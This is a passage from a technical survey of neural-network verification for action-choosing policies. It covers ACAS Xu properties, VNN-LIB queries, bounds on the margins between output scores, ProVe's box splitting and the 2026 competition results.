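| 10 | Intruder far away: clear-of-conflict | always-choose | 4 × 1 | proved on 1 |

Property 6 needs eight queries because its region consists of two boxes, each of which needs four. There is one box for each side of the aircraft, covering intruders at an angle of at least 0.7 radians from straight ahead.

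Properties 3 and 4 apply to all but three of the 45 networks, the ones for a previous advisory of clear-of-conflict and 60, 80 or 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues do not explain the omission, but with at least a minute left, clear-of-conflict may well be reasonable advice even when the intruder is straight ahead.

Property 2 is the odd one out. The network acts on the lowest score, so a proof that clear-of-conflict never has the *highest* would not show which advisory the pilot gets. In symbols, though, the property looks exactly like a never-choose property for a network where the highest score wins:

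$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X} \;\; \exists j \neq \text{COC}: \; y_j(x) > y_{\text{COC}}(x),$$

with COC short for clear-of-conflict. A reader with the wrong convention in mind would take it to forbid clear-of-conflict whenever the intruder is distant and slow, which is nearly the reverse of what anyone would want.

A counterexample to property 2 is more informative than a proof. It is an input where clear-of-conflict has the worst score, so some turn has a better one (unless all five scores are equal) and the network advises a turn although the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues found such inputs in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They attributed this to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn for all 36, and judged the behaviour acceptable. SpecRepair, by contrast, treats these inputs as unsafe and retrains networks to remove them. This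 disagreement is about whether property 2 is a good requirement, which proofs and counterexamples cannot settle.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network to correct it.

The Reluplex solver averaged about 11 minutes per network on property 3 and 5 minutes on property 4, but took 50 hours on the one network for property 6. Always-choose properties need more queries, but that can explain only part of the difference. The solver also had to cover a far larger region for property 6, where the intruder's distance varies by 50,000 feet, compared with 300 feet in properties 3 and 4.

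Katz and colleagues used the always-choose form in another experiment as well. They picked five inputs for one network and, for each, tested whether the advisory stayed the same when every input value could shift by up to $\delta$. Running the network once at the centre gives the advisory, and the rest is an ordinary always-choose property on a small box. For three of the points, Reluplex proved the property at every size tested, up to $\delta = 0.1$. For each of the other two it found a different advisory within $\delta = 0.05$ and proved that there was none within 0.025. Box size mattered a great deal for the running time: one point took 6 seconds at $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours at $\delta = 0.1$. (If both inputs are free to vary, the solver needs two copies of the network.)

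### Did earlier verifiers handle only single outputs?

In their paper on ProVe, Corsi and colleagues describe previous verification tools as checking whether the bounds of one output lie in a given interval. This is true of one kind of tool but not of all, since nine of the ten properties in the 2017 table compare scores. The way Reluplex works shows why that kind of tool has a limitation that Reluplex does not.

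Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It represents every node with variables and stores each weighted sum as an equation. To add the condition $y_0 \leq y_1$, it creates one more variable, $d = y_0 - y_1$, and requires $d \leq 0$. Each comparison therefore adds one equation, so the four inequalities in an ACAS Xu never-choose query add four. All the variables describe a single run of the network, so the solver cannot compare scores from different inputs, which is the error in the interval order test.

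Each ReLU node has one variable for its value before the activation function and one for its value after. Reluplex temporarily lets these values violate the ReLU function and repairs the violations one at a time. If it repairs the same node five times, it splits the problem in two, with the node active in one half and inactive in the other. Splitting on about 10% of the nodes often fixed the state of all the others. On property 3, the deepest chain of splits averaged 22 across the 42 networks.

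Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with other solvers on eight simple properties, each of which set a fixed limit on one output. Reluplex solved all eight. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within the four-hour limit, and none of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two. The properties that compare scores appear in the experiments that follow.

Corsi and colleagues' experiments also count against the broad claim. They compared ProVe with Neurify, a verifier from 2018, on 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, most of which compare scores. Neurify handled them, but more slowly, with mean times that add up to about 7 hours, compared with 19 minutes for ProVe. Some of that difference is because ProVe uses a graphics processor to work on many small regions in parallel. Neurify was faster on several of the easier properties.

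So the claim holds for methods that compute an interval for each output and then use only those intervals. Even these methods can check simple comparisons on a modified network, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge, though with some overhead.

### A never-choose query in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the specification language that the field's annual competition uses. A query describes the input region and the outputs to search for, and the network itself sits in a separate file, usually in a format called ONNX. For the three-action example on [−1, 1], the query for "never choose action 0" looks like this in version 2.0, after an opening line that gives the version number:

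```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[2]))
```

The declaration names the network's one input and three outputs. Operators come before their arguments, so `(>= Y[0] Y[1])` means $y_0 \geq y_1$, and indices start at zero. The first two assertions define the input region. The other two describe the violation, in which action 0's score is at least as high as each of the other two scores. For a network that chooses the action with the lowest score, the last two assertions would use `<=`.

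The word "assert" is a little misleading, because the user is not claiming that these lines are true of the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions hold at once. No such input exists here, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. A user who asserted the requirement itself, that $y_1$ or $y_2$ exceeds $y_0$, would get "satisfiable" and an input at which the network behaves as required.

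The language has no operator for "the highest of these", so the user writes out each comparison. It does have "or", which allows an always-choose property to go into one file. For "always choose action 1", a single line replaces the last two:

```
(assert (or (>= Y[0] Y[1]) (>= Y[2] Y[1])))
```

A verifier that doesn't support "or" needs either two files or a tool that splits the query. An allowed-set property can also be written as one assertion, using an "or" that contains an "and" group for each forbidden action.

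Version 2.0 keeps the logical connectives and comparisons of version 1.0, so these formulas could already be written in the older version. There, variables whose names begin with X are inputs and those whose names begin with Y are outputs, and Roy and colleagues give an example that compares two outputs. But version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and different solvers accepted incompatible variants of the language. It also did not define what a query means mathematically, so there was no agreed standard for proving that a solver, or a tool that writes queries for one, was correct.

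*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, with a grammar, a formal semantics and ready-made software for reading queries. In tests, that software ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than the query-reading code in some existing solvers. The 2026 paper by Roy and colleagues sets out the theory. The meaning of a query depends on the network file, but ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore list the minimum that any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function that each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A new release of ONNX then requires new entries for the list but no new version of VNN-LIB. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to catch inconsistencies.

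The new syntax also supports networks with several inputs or outputs, conditions on hidden nodes, and explicit number types. A query can declare more than one network and mark one as equal to another, which gives two copies of the same policy with separate inputs. In version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into one larger network. This meant that they verified a different file from the one they deployed, and that the solver could not reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

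## Proving a comparison by bounding the difference between outputs

A tool that bounds outputs one at a time can still prove $y_j > y_i$ if the user adds an output to the network for the margin $y_j - y_i$. The tool then has to prove that this output stays above zero. How the user builds the extended network matters a good deal.

### Merging the subtraction into the last layer

Appending a layer with a weight of 1 on $y_j$ and −1 on $y_i$ is the obvious construction, but plain interval bound propagation gains nothing from it. The new layer receives one interval per score and subtracts them, which repeats the interval order test. In the earlier two-action network, with $y_0 = 2h_1 + h_2 + 0.5$ and $y_1 = h_1 + h_2$, the computed intervals are $[0.5, 3.5]$ and $[0, 2]$. The computed lower limit of the margin $y_0 - y_1$ is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, so the property stays undecided.

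Gowal and colleagues avoid this with a step they call elision of the last layer. A policy network normally computes its scores in a final linear layer. The subtraction is linear too, so the user can combine the two steps into one before any intervals come into it. If $w_i$ is the row of weights for score $i$ and $b_i$ is its constant,

$$y_j - y_i = (w_j - w_i) \cdot h + (b_j - b_i).$$

In the example, this gives $(2-1)h_1 + (1-1)h_2 + 0.5 = h_1 + 0.5$. Since $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, the margin lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so one pass proves the property.

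Let $r_k$ be half the width of the interval for hidden node $k$. Subtracting separate intervals gives a margin interval with half-width $\sum_k (|w_{jk}| + |w_{ik}|)\, r_k$, and merging gives one with half-width $\sum_k |w_{jk} - w_{ik}|\, r_k$. Both intervals have the same centre. A node whose two weights have opposite signs contributes equally to both sums. If the signs agree, merging reduces the node's contribution by twice the smaller absolute weight, times $r_k$. Both nodes in the example have $r_k = 0.5$ and a smaller absolute weight of 1, so each contribution falls by 1, and the lower limit rises from −1.5 to 0.5.

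Merging therefore removes anything the last layer adds equally to both scores. Adding $100x$ to each score in the example made their intervals almost useless. Subtracting those intervals gives a lower limit of −199.5 on the difference, but the merged row is still $h_1 + 0.5$.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how much precision interval bounds lose in deeper networks. For a network with only linear layers $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and inputs that vary by $\epsilon$, the exact half-widths of the outputs are $|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon$, while layer-by-layer intervals give $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon$. Taking absolute values early makes terms add up that should cancel. Merging the margin into the last layer moves one multiplication inside the absolute value. ReLU nodes prevent this merging from continuing back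 to the first layer, and the bounds can lose much of their precision in those earlier layers. The paper shows that in randomly initialised linear networks, the ratio of exact to computed width falls exponentially with depth.

Training can reduce these losses. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep the merged limits on the correct side of zero, which made the intervals much tighter. At the smaller of two noise levels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they could not prove correct classification for 2.23% of test images, compared with 3.67% for the best earlier method. Mao and colleagues warn that such training heavily constrains the weights and reduces accuracy.

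### Exact limits on margins settle always-choose properties

Exact bounds on each action's score may not be enough to prove a true comparison, but exact bounds on the difference between two scores always are. Mao and colleagues prove that, for a continuous network on a closed box, action $t$ has the strictly highest score everywhere if and only if the exact upper bound of $y_i - y_t$ is below zero for every rival $i$.

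If the upper limit of every difference $y_i - y_t$ is negative, $t$ wins at each input. Conversely, suppose that $t$ wins at each input. Each difference is continuous, so on a closed box it reaches its largest value at some input. Since $t$ wins at that input too, the largest value is negative. The converse can fail if the box does not include its edges. For example, on the range $0 < x \leq 1$, a difference of $-x$ is always negative, but its upper limit is 0.

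When margin bounds fail to prove an always-choose property, either the property is false or the bounds are too loose. Mao and colleagues illustrate the second case with a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1. Class 1's score exceeds class 2's by at least 0.3 for all these inputs, but layer-by-layer intervals on the two scores allow class 2 to lead by 0.6.

Bounding margins is now the standard formulation. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, defines a verifier as a program that minimises the winning score minus each of the others over the input region. De Palma subtracts in the opposite order from Mao and colleagues, so a proof needs positive lower bounds instead of negative upper bounds. A complete verifier computes the minimum exactly, usually by branch and bound, while an incomplete one computes a lower bound on it, which takes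 less computation. Exact minimisation can be very slow, so much of the work in this area aims to tighten the bounds from incomplete verifiers.

### Keeping track of the shared input

Merging helps only with hidden nodes that both scores use. For example, let $y_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1.5)$ and $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The margin $y_0 - y_1$ is always at least 0.5. But each score uses a separate hidden node, and the nodes' intervals are $[0.5, 2.5]$ and $[0, 1]$, so the merged row gives a lower limit of $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Reaching that limit would require $x = -1$ in the first node and $x = 1$ in the second at the same time.

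CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, bound each node with straight lines instead of constants. An active ReLU node already is a straight line. For a node whose input $z$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the lines are

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

To find a lower limit for the margin, the verifier starts from the merged row and works backwards. It replaces each node that has a positive weight with its lower line and each node that has a negative weight with its upper line, until only the inputs remain. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1.5)$ is simply $x + 1.5$, and the upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $(x + 1)/2$. So

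$$y_0 - y_1 \;\geq\; (x + 1.5) - \frac{x + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x}{2} + 1 \;\geq\; 0.5,$$

which proves the property. The two $x$ terms partly cancel before the verifier puts in any number for $x$. The order is essential: a tool that uses the same lines to compute an interval for each score and then subtracts the intervals gets −0.5 again.

Zonotopes give a similar result but work forwards. They write each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. Here $x = e_1$, so $y_0 = 1.5 + e_1$. The undecided node becomes $y_1 = 0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2$, where the new unknown $e_2$ covers the error from replacing the ReLU function with a straight band. Subtracting gives $1.25 + 0.5e_1 - 0.25e_2$, which is at least 0.5. With either method, it no longer matters whether the user merges the subtraction or appends it, because linear layers lose no precision.

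### Never-choose properties need a maximum

A never-choose property allows different rivals to beat the action on different inputs. If no single rival beats it on every input, even exact bounds on the individual margins cannot prove the property. In the earlier three-action example, $y_0 = -0.1$, $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = -x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, so the network never chooses action 0. The margins over action 0 are $x + 0.1$ and $-x + 0.1$, and both range over exactly $[-0.9, 1.1]$. If $y_2$ were $x$ instead of $-x$, both ranges would be the same, but the network would choose action 0 at $x = -1$.

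The quantity to bound is the largest margin over action $i$, which SpecRepair minimises to find counterexamples. The user can compute this maximum by appending ReLU nodes to the network, because $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. With $k$ actions, this takes $k - 2$ steps.

Plain intervals work poorly with this construction because the best lower limit they can give for a maximum is the highest of the separate lower limits, here −0.9. That limit is positive only if a single rival beats action $i$ across the whole region, which is stronger than requiring some rival, possibly a different one each time, to beat it at each point.

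A weighted sum of margins avoids the maximum altogether. Choose weights $\lambda_j \geq 0$ and suppose that

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_j \big( y_j(x) - y_i(x) \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region.}$$

Then the network never chooses $i$. If it could choose $i$ at some input, every margin there would be zero or negative, so their sum with non-negative weights would be at most zero, which contradicts the inequality. The positive term can belong to a different rival at each input, so the proof works even if no single rival beats $i$ at every input.

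The sum is linear in the scores, so it merges into the last layer like an ordinary margin. With weights of ½ in the example,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x + 0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-x + 0.1) = 0.1.$$

The terms in $x$ cancel in the weights themselves, and a single interval pass proves the property.

There is a close connection between the weights and the slope $\alpha$ in the linear bounds. Applying the lower line to the appended maximum gives

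$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) \;\geq\; \alpha a + (1 - \alpha) b,$$

so choosing a slope amounts to choosing weights. A slope of 0 or 1, the only two that DeepPoly uses, picks out one rival and gives −0.9 in the example. A slope of ½ gives 0.1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe in the 2026 competition report, so on an appended maximum it would in effect be searching for good weights.

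Suitable weights do not always exist. Let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ as before, with scores

$$y_0 = 0, \qquad y_1 = 1 - 4h_1, \qquad y_2 = 1 - 4h_2.$$

At every input, at least one rival action scores exactly 1, so action 0 always loses by a wide margin. But the weighted sum is $\lambda_2 - 3\lambda_1$ at $x = 1$ and $\lambda_1 - 3\lambda_2$ at $x = -1$. These two values add up to $-2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, so they cannot both be positive.

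The general condition for weights to exist is that no average of margin lists from the region has all its entries at or below zero. Here the lists are $(-3, 1)$ at $x = 1$ and $(1, -3)$ at $x = -1$, and their average is $(-1, -1)$, which violates the condition. If no ReLU node changes state in the region, each margin is a linear function of the input, and an average of margin lists is the list at the averaged input, so weights exist whenever the property is true. This is why splitting the region helps. For $x \geq 0$ all the weight can go on action 2, and for $x \leq 0$ it can all go on action 1.

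The proof is valid however the weights are chosen. A user could run the network on some sample inputs from the region, use a small linear program to find the weights that maximize the lowest weighted sum over those samples, and then check those weights with a single pass. If the best weights fail on the samples, no weights can work for the whole region.

The same approach covers all the forms of comparison property:

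| Property | What must stay above zero |
|---|---|
| Prefer $j$ to $i$ | $y_j - y_i$ |
| Always choose $i$ | $y_i - y_j$, for each rival $j$ |
| Never choose $i$ | the largest $y_j - y_i$, or a weighted sum of them |
| Choose within a set of allowed actions | for each forbidden $b$, the largest $y_a - y_b$ over allowed $a$, or a weighted sum |

### Solvers that take the inequalities directly

Some verifiers need neither an appended layer nor weights to compare outputs. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, sent the same kinds of query to three engines. The policies they studied control computer networks, for example by picking one of six bitrates for the next few seconds of a video. Their queries contain conditions of the form "this output is at least as high as every other output", which all three engines accept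 directly. The engines do not natively support the operation that returns the index of the highest output.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is an SMT solver, so it combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Like Reluplex, it adds each inequality to its linear constraints.

Gurobi is a general optimiser that needs the whole network as a mixed-integer program. Each undecided ReLU node, with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $h$, gets a variable $d$ that can only be 0 or 1:

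$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq z, \qquad h \leq u\,d, \qquad h \leq z - l(1 - d).$$

Setting $d = 1$ forces $h = z$, and $d = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The scores are then linear in the variables, and a never-choose query adds $y_i \geq y_j$ for each rival $j$. A more informative query adds a variable $t$, requires $y_i - y_j \geq t$ for every $j$, and maximizes $t$. In the three-action example the maximum is −0.1, so some rival always scores at least 0.1 higher than action 0. Zangooei and colleagues first run a quick bound propagation to find nodes that are active or inactive throughout the region, since these don't need a $d$.

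The third engine, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. Zangooei and colleagues found that the engines often succeeded on different queries, so trying a second engine can help when the first leaves a query undecided.

### Using the output conditions to tighten inner bounds

A verifier looking for a violation only needs to consider inputs that violate the property. At such an input, every margin over action $i$ is zero or negative, which also restricts the values of the hidden nodes. INVPROP, a method from 2023, uses this restriction, with the same kind of non-negative weights as the weighted sum.

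Suppose that the verifier wants a lower limit for some inner value $v(x)$, where $m_j(x)$ is the margin of rival $j$ over action $i$. For any weights $\lambda_j \geq 0$, every violating input satisfies

$$v(x) \;\geq\; v(x) + \sum_j \lambda_j m_j(x),$$

because the added terms are at most zero. A lower limit for the right-hand side over the whole region is therefore a valid lower limit for $v$ at the violating inputs. Good weights can make it much higher than the original one. In the three-action example, let $v$ be the input $x$ itself and put a weight of 1 on $m_2 = -x + 0.1$. The right-hand side is then 0.1, so any violation must have $x \geq 0.1$. The same reasoning with $m_1$ gives $x \leq -0.1$. No input meets both limits, so there is no violation. If $v$ is simply zero, the inequality reduces to the weighted-sum proof.

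Zangooei and colleagues report that using output conditions to tighten inner bounds substantially improved α,β-CROWN on their queries, which usually impose several inequalities at once. This is consistent with the mathematics, since each extra inequality gives the verifier another weight to adjust. A never-choose query has $k - 1$ inequalities.

Other tools use related ideas. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition to α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of the region that cannot contain a violation and tightens the inner bounds for the rest. In its developers' tests on proofs that a neural controller is stable, it cut both problem size and running time by more than half. CORA repeatedly shrinks an enclosure around the set of unsafe inputs.

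### Is changing the network too much trouble?

The developers of ProVe objected that someone has to modify the network by hand and that the change adds overhead.

Users now rarely have to modify the network by hand, because they can state the comparisons in a VNN-LIB query. Agate, an entrant in the 2026 competition, automatically combines the network and the query into a single model. The LinearizeNN benchmark, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, is an exception. It compares the network's output with a linear function of its input, which the older version of VNN-LIB could not express, so the designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output, followed by an extra linear layer. The older version could not have expressed a weighted sum of margins either.

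Merging never added much overhead. An ACAS Xu network has 50 nodes in its last hidden layer and five outputs, so its final layer has 255 weights and constants. The four margins of an always-choose property need only 204, so the merged network is slightly smaller than the original. Appending a maximum over four rivals adds three ReLU nodes to the existing 300, if the file format allows values to skip a layer.

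Merging the network by hand calls for caution because the agent still runs the original network. A swapped row or a wrong sign in the merged network would produce a proof that doesn't apply to the original. Running both networks on a few hundred random inputs and comparing the margins should catch most such mistakes.

### Results in the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is still the competition's clearest test of discrete action choice, and current tools handle it comfortably. Each of the 186 instances had a limit of 116 seconds. Selected results from Ladner and colleagues:

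| Tool | Proved | Refuted | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 3 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 2 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 101 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 |

The last two rows help separate the effect of good bounds from that of splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and applies linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but does not split the input region. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate uses plain intervals, which are much looser, but splits the input region, and it proved 85. (It refuted none because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.) Good margin bounds alone are therefore not enough for regions as large as these. The three tools that decided every property combine relational bounds with splitting.

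Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it came second overall.

The results do not label each instance with its property. Properties 1 to 4 account for 45 instances each, however, and if they are listed in that order, the verdicts closely match those from 2017. Property 1 is now proved on all 45 networks, including the four that Katz and colleagues left undecided. By elimination, property 7, also undecided in 2017, is false. Properties 3 and 4 fail on the seventh, eighth and ninth networks, the three that Katz and colleagues excluded. On property 3, PyRAT took at most 3.3 seconds per network, not counting start-up time. Reluplex averaged about 11 minutes on the networks it checked, though on older hardware.

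The competition's other control benchmarks mostly concern thresholds on outputs rather than choices between actions. Some are harder. In one, on the stability of a neural quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances, proving 68, and no other tool proved any.

Results on image classifiers give a better idea of the limits of verification, because "the label stays the same under small changes" is an always-choose property. On two networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, the best tool decided 160 of 200 instances. On a set that the organisers chose partly for its difficulty, the best tool decided 38 of 60. Many robot policies now act on camera images, and verifying them would involve similar problems.

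### Keeping the action module small

One response is to design the policy so that only a small part of it needs verifying. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's policy into two modules. A large controller, built from pretrained vision and language models, takes the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module takes this list and simple sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, and picks the action. The safety module has two layers of 32 units, about a fifth as many hidden units as an ACAS Xu network.

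The properties compare outputs over regions of the sensor readings. One indoor robot has 11 distance readings and can turn left, turn right or go forward. If the three middle readings are all at most 0.2 metres, it must never go forward. If the three leftmost readings are all at most 0.2 metres, it must never turn left or go forward, so it must always turn right.

Each property has to hold for every list of numbers that the controller could possibly send. The guarantee therefore holds whatever mistake the large model makes, even if it completely misreads the scene. However, the verifier must also cover combinations of numbers that the controller would never produce.

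These results come with a statistical guarantee rather than a full proof. The tool, an extension of ε-ProVe, looks for boxes in which the module appears safe, and with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. It certified 99.4% of the volume for a simple two-dimensional task and between 78.9% and 91.2% for simulated indoor and outdoor robots, in at most 55 minutes. Corsi and colleagues call these percentages shares of the input domain, but the indoor figures are hard to reconcile with that description. If a property applies only when all its listed readings are short, the five indoor properties restrict the robot in less than 1% of the domain, so more than 99% would be safe by definition. The 78.9% is presumably a share of the regions where some property applies.

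It could not have reached 100% in any case. When the three leftmost and the three rightmost readings are all below 0.2 metres, the properties together forbid all three actions, so no network can satisfy them all.

Outside the certified boxes, a separate program called a shield checks each action as the robot runs and replaces the unsafe ones. With the shield, no simulated robot violated a property, and the shield changed at most about 1% of actions. However, it reduced the success rate of one of the two indoor controllers from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a physical robot, the policy reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs both with and without the shield, but it collided in five runs without the shield and in none with it. Eighteen runs are too few to show that collisions are rare with the shield, since a policy that collides in 15% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all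 18 without a collision.

The design works only for requirements that can be stated in terms of the simple sensors' readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. Recognising the glass requires the camera and the large model, which no verifier can yet handle.

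## Splitting the input region until the outputs separate

Intervals computed separately for each output are more likely to be disjoint on a small input region, so Corsi and colleagues designed ProVe to split the region into boxes and apply the interval order test to each one. Adding up the sizes of the boxes that fail also gives an measure of how much of the region violates the property, which a single counterexample cannot provide.

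### How ProVe works

ProVe keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the property's input region, and repeats four steps:

1. Bound every score on every box in the list with interval bound propagation.
2. Apply the interval order test to each box. For the property $y_0 > y_1$, a box is proved if $u_1 < l_0$, violated if $u_0 < l_1$, and undecided otherwise.
3. Remove the proved and violated boxes, and add the size of the violated ones to a running total.
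4. Cut each undecided box in half along one input, and put both halves on the list.

The run ends when the list is empty. If no box was violated, the property holds on the whole region.

Splitting also suits never-choose properties, because the action that outscores the forbidden one can differ from box to box. In the earlier example with scores $-0.1$, $x$ and $-x$, the test cannot rule out action 0 on the whole region from −1 to 1, but it can after one cut at zero. Action 2 scores at least 0 on the left half and action 1 scores at least 0 on the right half, so each beats action 0's score of −0.1 there.

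The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. ProVe stores the list as a matrix with one row per box and two columns per input, for the lower and upper limits. Multiplying this matrix by a second one, made of two slightly altered identity matrices, produces both halves of every box in one operation.

Corsi and colleagues chose plain intervals partly because they considered tighter methods, such as linear bounds, hard to run in parallel. This is no longer a good reason, because newer tools compute linear bounds for many boxes at once on the same hardware.

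Halving could go on forever, so the user also sets a precision $\epsilon$ that limits how finely ProVe cuts. For a robot with a laser scanner, Corsi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the scanner's precision. As printed, the paper's matrices also use $\epsilon$ to separate the two halves, which leaves a strip around each cut that belongs to neither half. The strip's width is $2\epsilon$ times the box's upper limit.

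### The two-action example by halving

The earlier network with $y_0 = 2h_1 + h_2 + 0.5$ and $y_1 = h_1 + h_2$ defeated the interval order test on the region from −1 to 1, although $y_0$ is always higher by at least 0.5. Halving settles it after 13 boxes:

| Box | Limits on $y_0$ | Limits on $y_1$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0 to 2 | undecided |
| −1 to 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | undecided |
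| 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 1 | undecided |
| −1 to −0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | undecided |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 | proved |
| −1 to −0.75 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1 | proved |
| −0.75 to −0.5 | 1 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | proved |
| −0.5 to −0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | proved |
| −0.25 to 0 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | proved |
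| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | proved |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | proved |

The seven proved boxes cover the region, so together they prove the property. (ProVe's published pseudocode makes one cut before its first test, which would save one box.)

Three of the boxes of width 0.5 narrowly fail because the upper limit of $y_1$ equals the lower limit of $y_0$. To the left of zero, both scores change by the width of the box and the margin is 0.5, so the test succeeds there only on boxes narrower than 0.5. Bounding the merged margin proves the same property with a single box.

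### How the number of boxes grows

The same reasoning shows how expensive splitting can be. Take $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two scores that share a large term:

$$y_0 = M(x_1 + \dots + x_n) + 1, \qquad y_1 = M(x_1 + \dots + x_n).$$

The margin is 1 at every input. Now consider a box with side lengths $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and let $s$ be the lowest value that the sum of the inputs takes there. The lower limit of $y_0$ is $Ms + 1$, and the upper limit of $y_1$ is $M(s + w_1 + \dots + w_n)$. The test succeeds only if

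$$M(w_1 + \dots + w_n) < 1.$$

If all the sides are equal, each must be shorter than $1/(Mn)$, so covering the region takes more than $(Mn)^n$ boxes. Using long thin boxes does not lower this bound, because a cube has the largest volume for a given total side length.

With $M = 10$ and $n = 5$, the sides must be shorter than 0.02, so the proof needs more than $50^5$ (312.5 million) boxes. Halving needs somewhat more because it cannot produce sides just under 0.02. Halving the five inputs in turn leaves $2^{29}$ boxes, about 537 million, after examining twice as many. Doubling $M$ multiplies the minimum number of boxes by 32, and adding a sixth input multiplies it by about 150.

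Tighter limits on the individual scores would not reduce the number of boxes, since the limits in this example are already exact. But in the merged margin, the two terms in $M$ cancel and leave exactly 1, so one box is enough.

For a real network, the boxes rarely all need to be the same size. ProVe uses small boxes only where the margin is small compared with how much the scores vary. But an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and many robots have more.

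### Cutting inputs or fixing ReLU states

A verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU node, as Reluplex does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer both kinds of split in *PREMAP* and compare them. Halving a box once along each of $d$ inputs gives $2^d$ smaller boxes, so they recommend splitting on inputs only when there are few, as in many reinforcement learning tasks. For images, they split on ReLU states. Fixing a node's state removes the error from approximating that node, and there are only finitely many states to fix.

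For mapping the inputs that lead to a given action, Zhang and colleagues found that the common rule of cutting the longest side of the box gained little per cut. They instead try a cut along each input and keep the one that most enlarges the mapped volume. When splitting on ReLU nodes, they prefer the node that divides the volume most evenly.

Splitting on ReLU states helps little if a tool compares separate output intervals. In the two-action example, fixing the states of both nodes produces the boxes from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, which are still undecided in the table. Every node is now linear, so the tool has no ReLUs left to split. If the tool bounds the margin instead, fixing every state makes the margin a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming finds its exact minimum.

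Cutting inputs also works much better with margin bounds. Add $100x$ to both scores in an example from the previous section:

$$y_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1.5) + 100x, \qquad y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 100x,$$

with $x$ between −1 and 1. Merging the subtraction into the last layer removes the $100x$, but the lower limit of the margin is still −0.5, so the property is undecided. After one cut at zero, the limit is 0.5 on each side. The proof takes three boxes in all. With separate intervals for the two scores, halving has to examine 585.

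*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later version of ProVe that can call another verifier, such as Neurify, to bound each box. ε-ProVe, a sampling-based successor, adds an output node for the margin before it starts splitting the input region.

### Violation rate and safe rate

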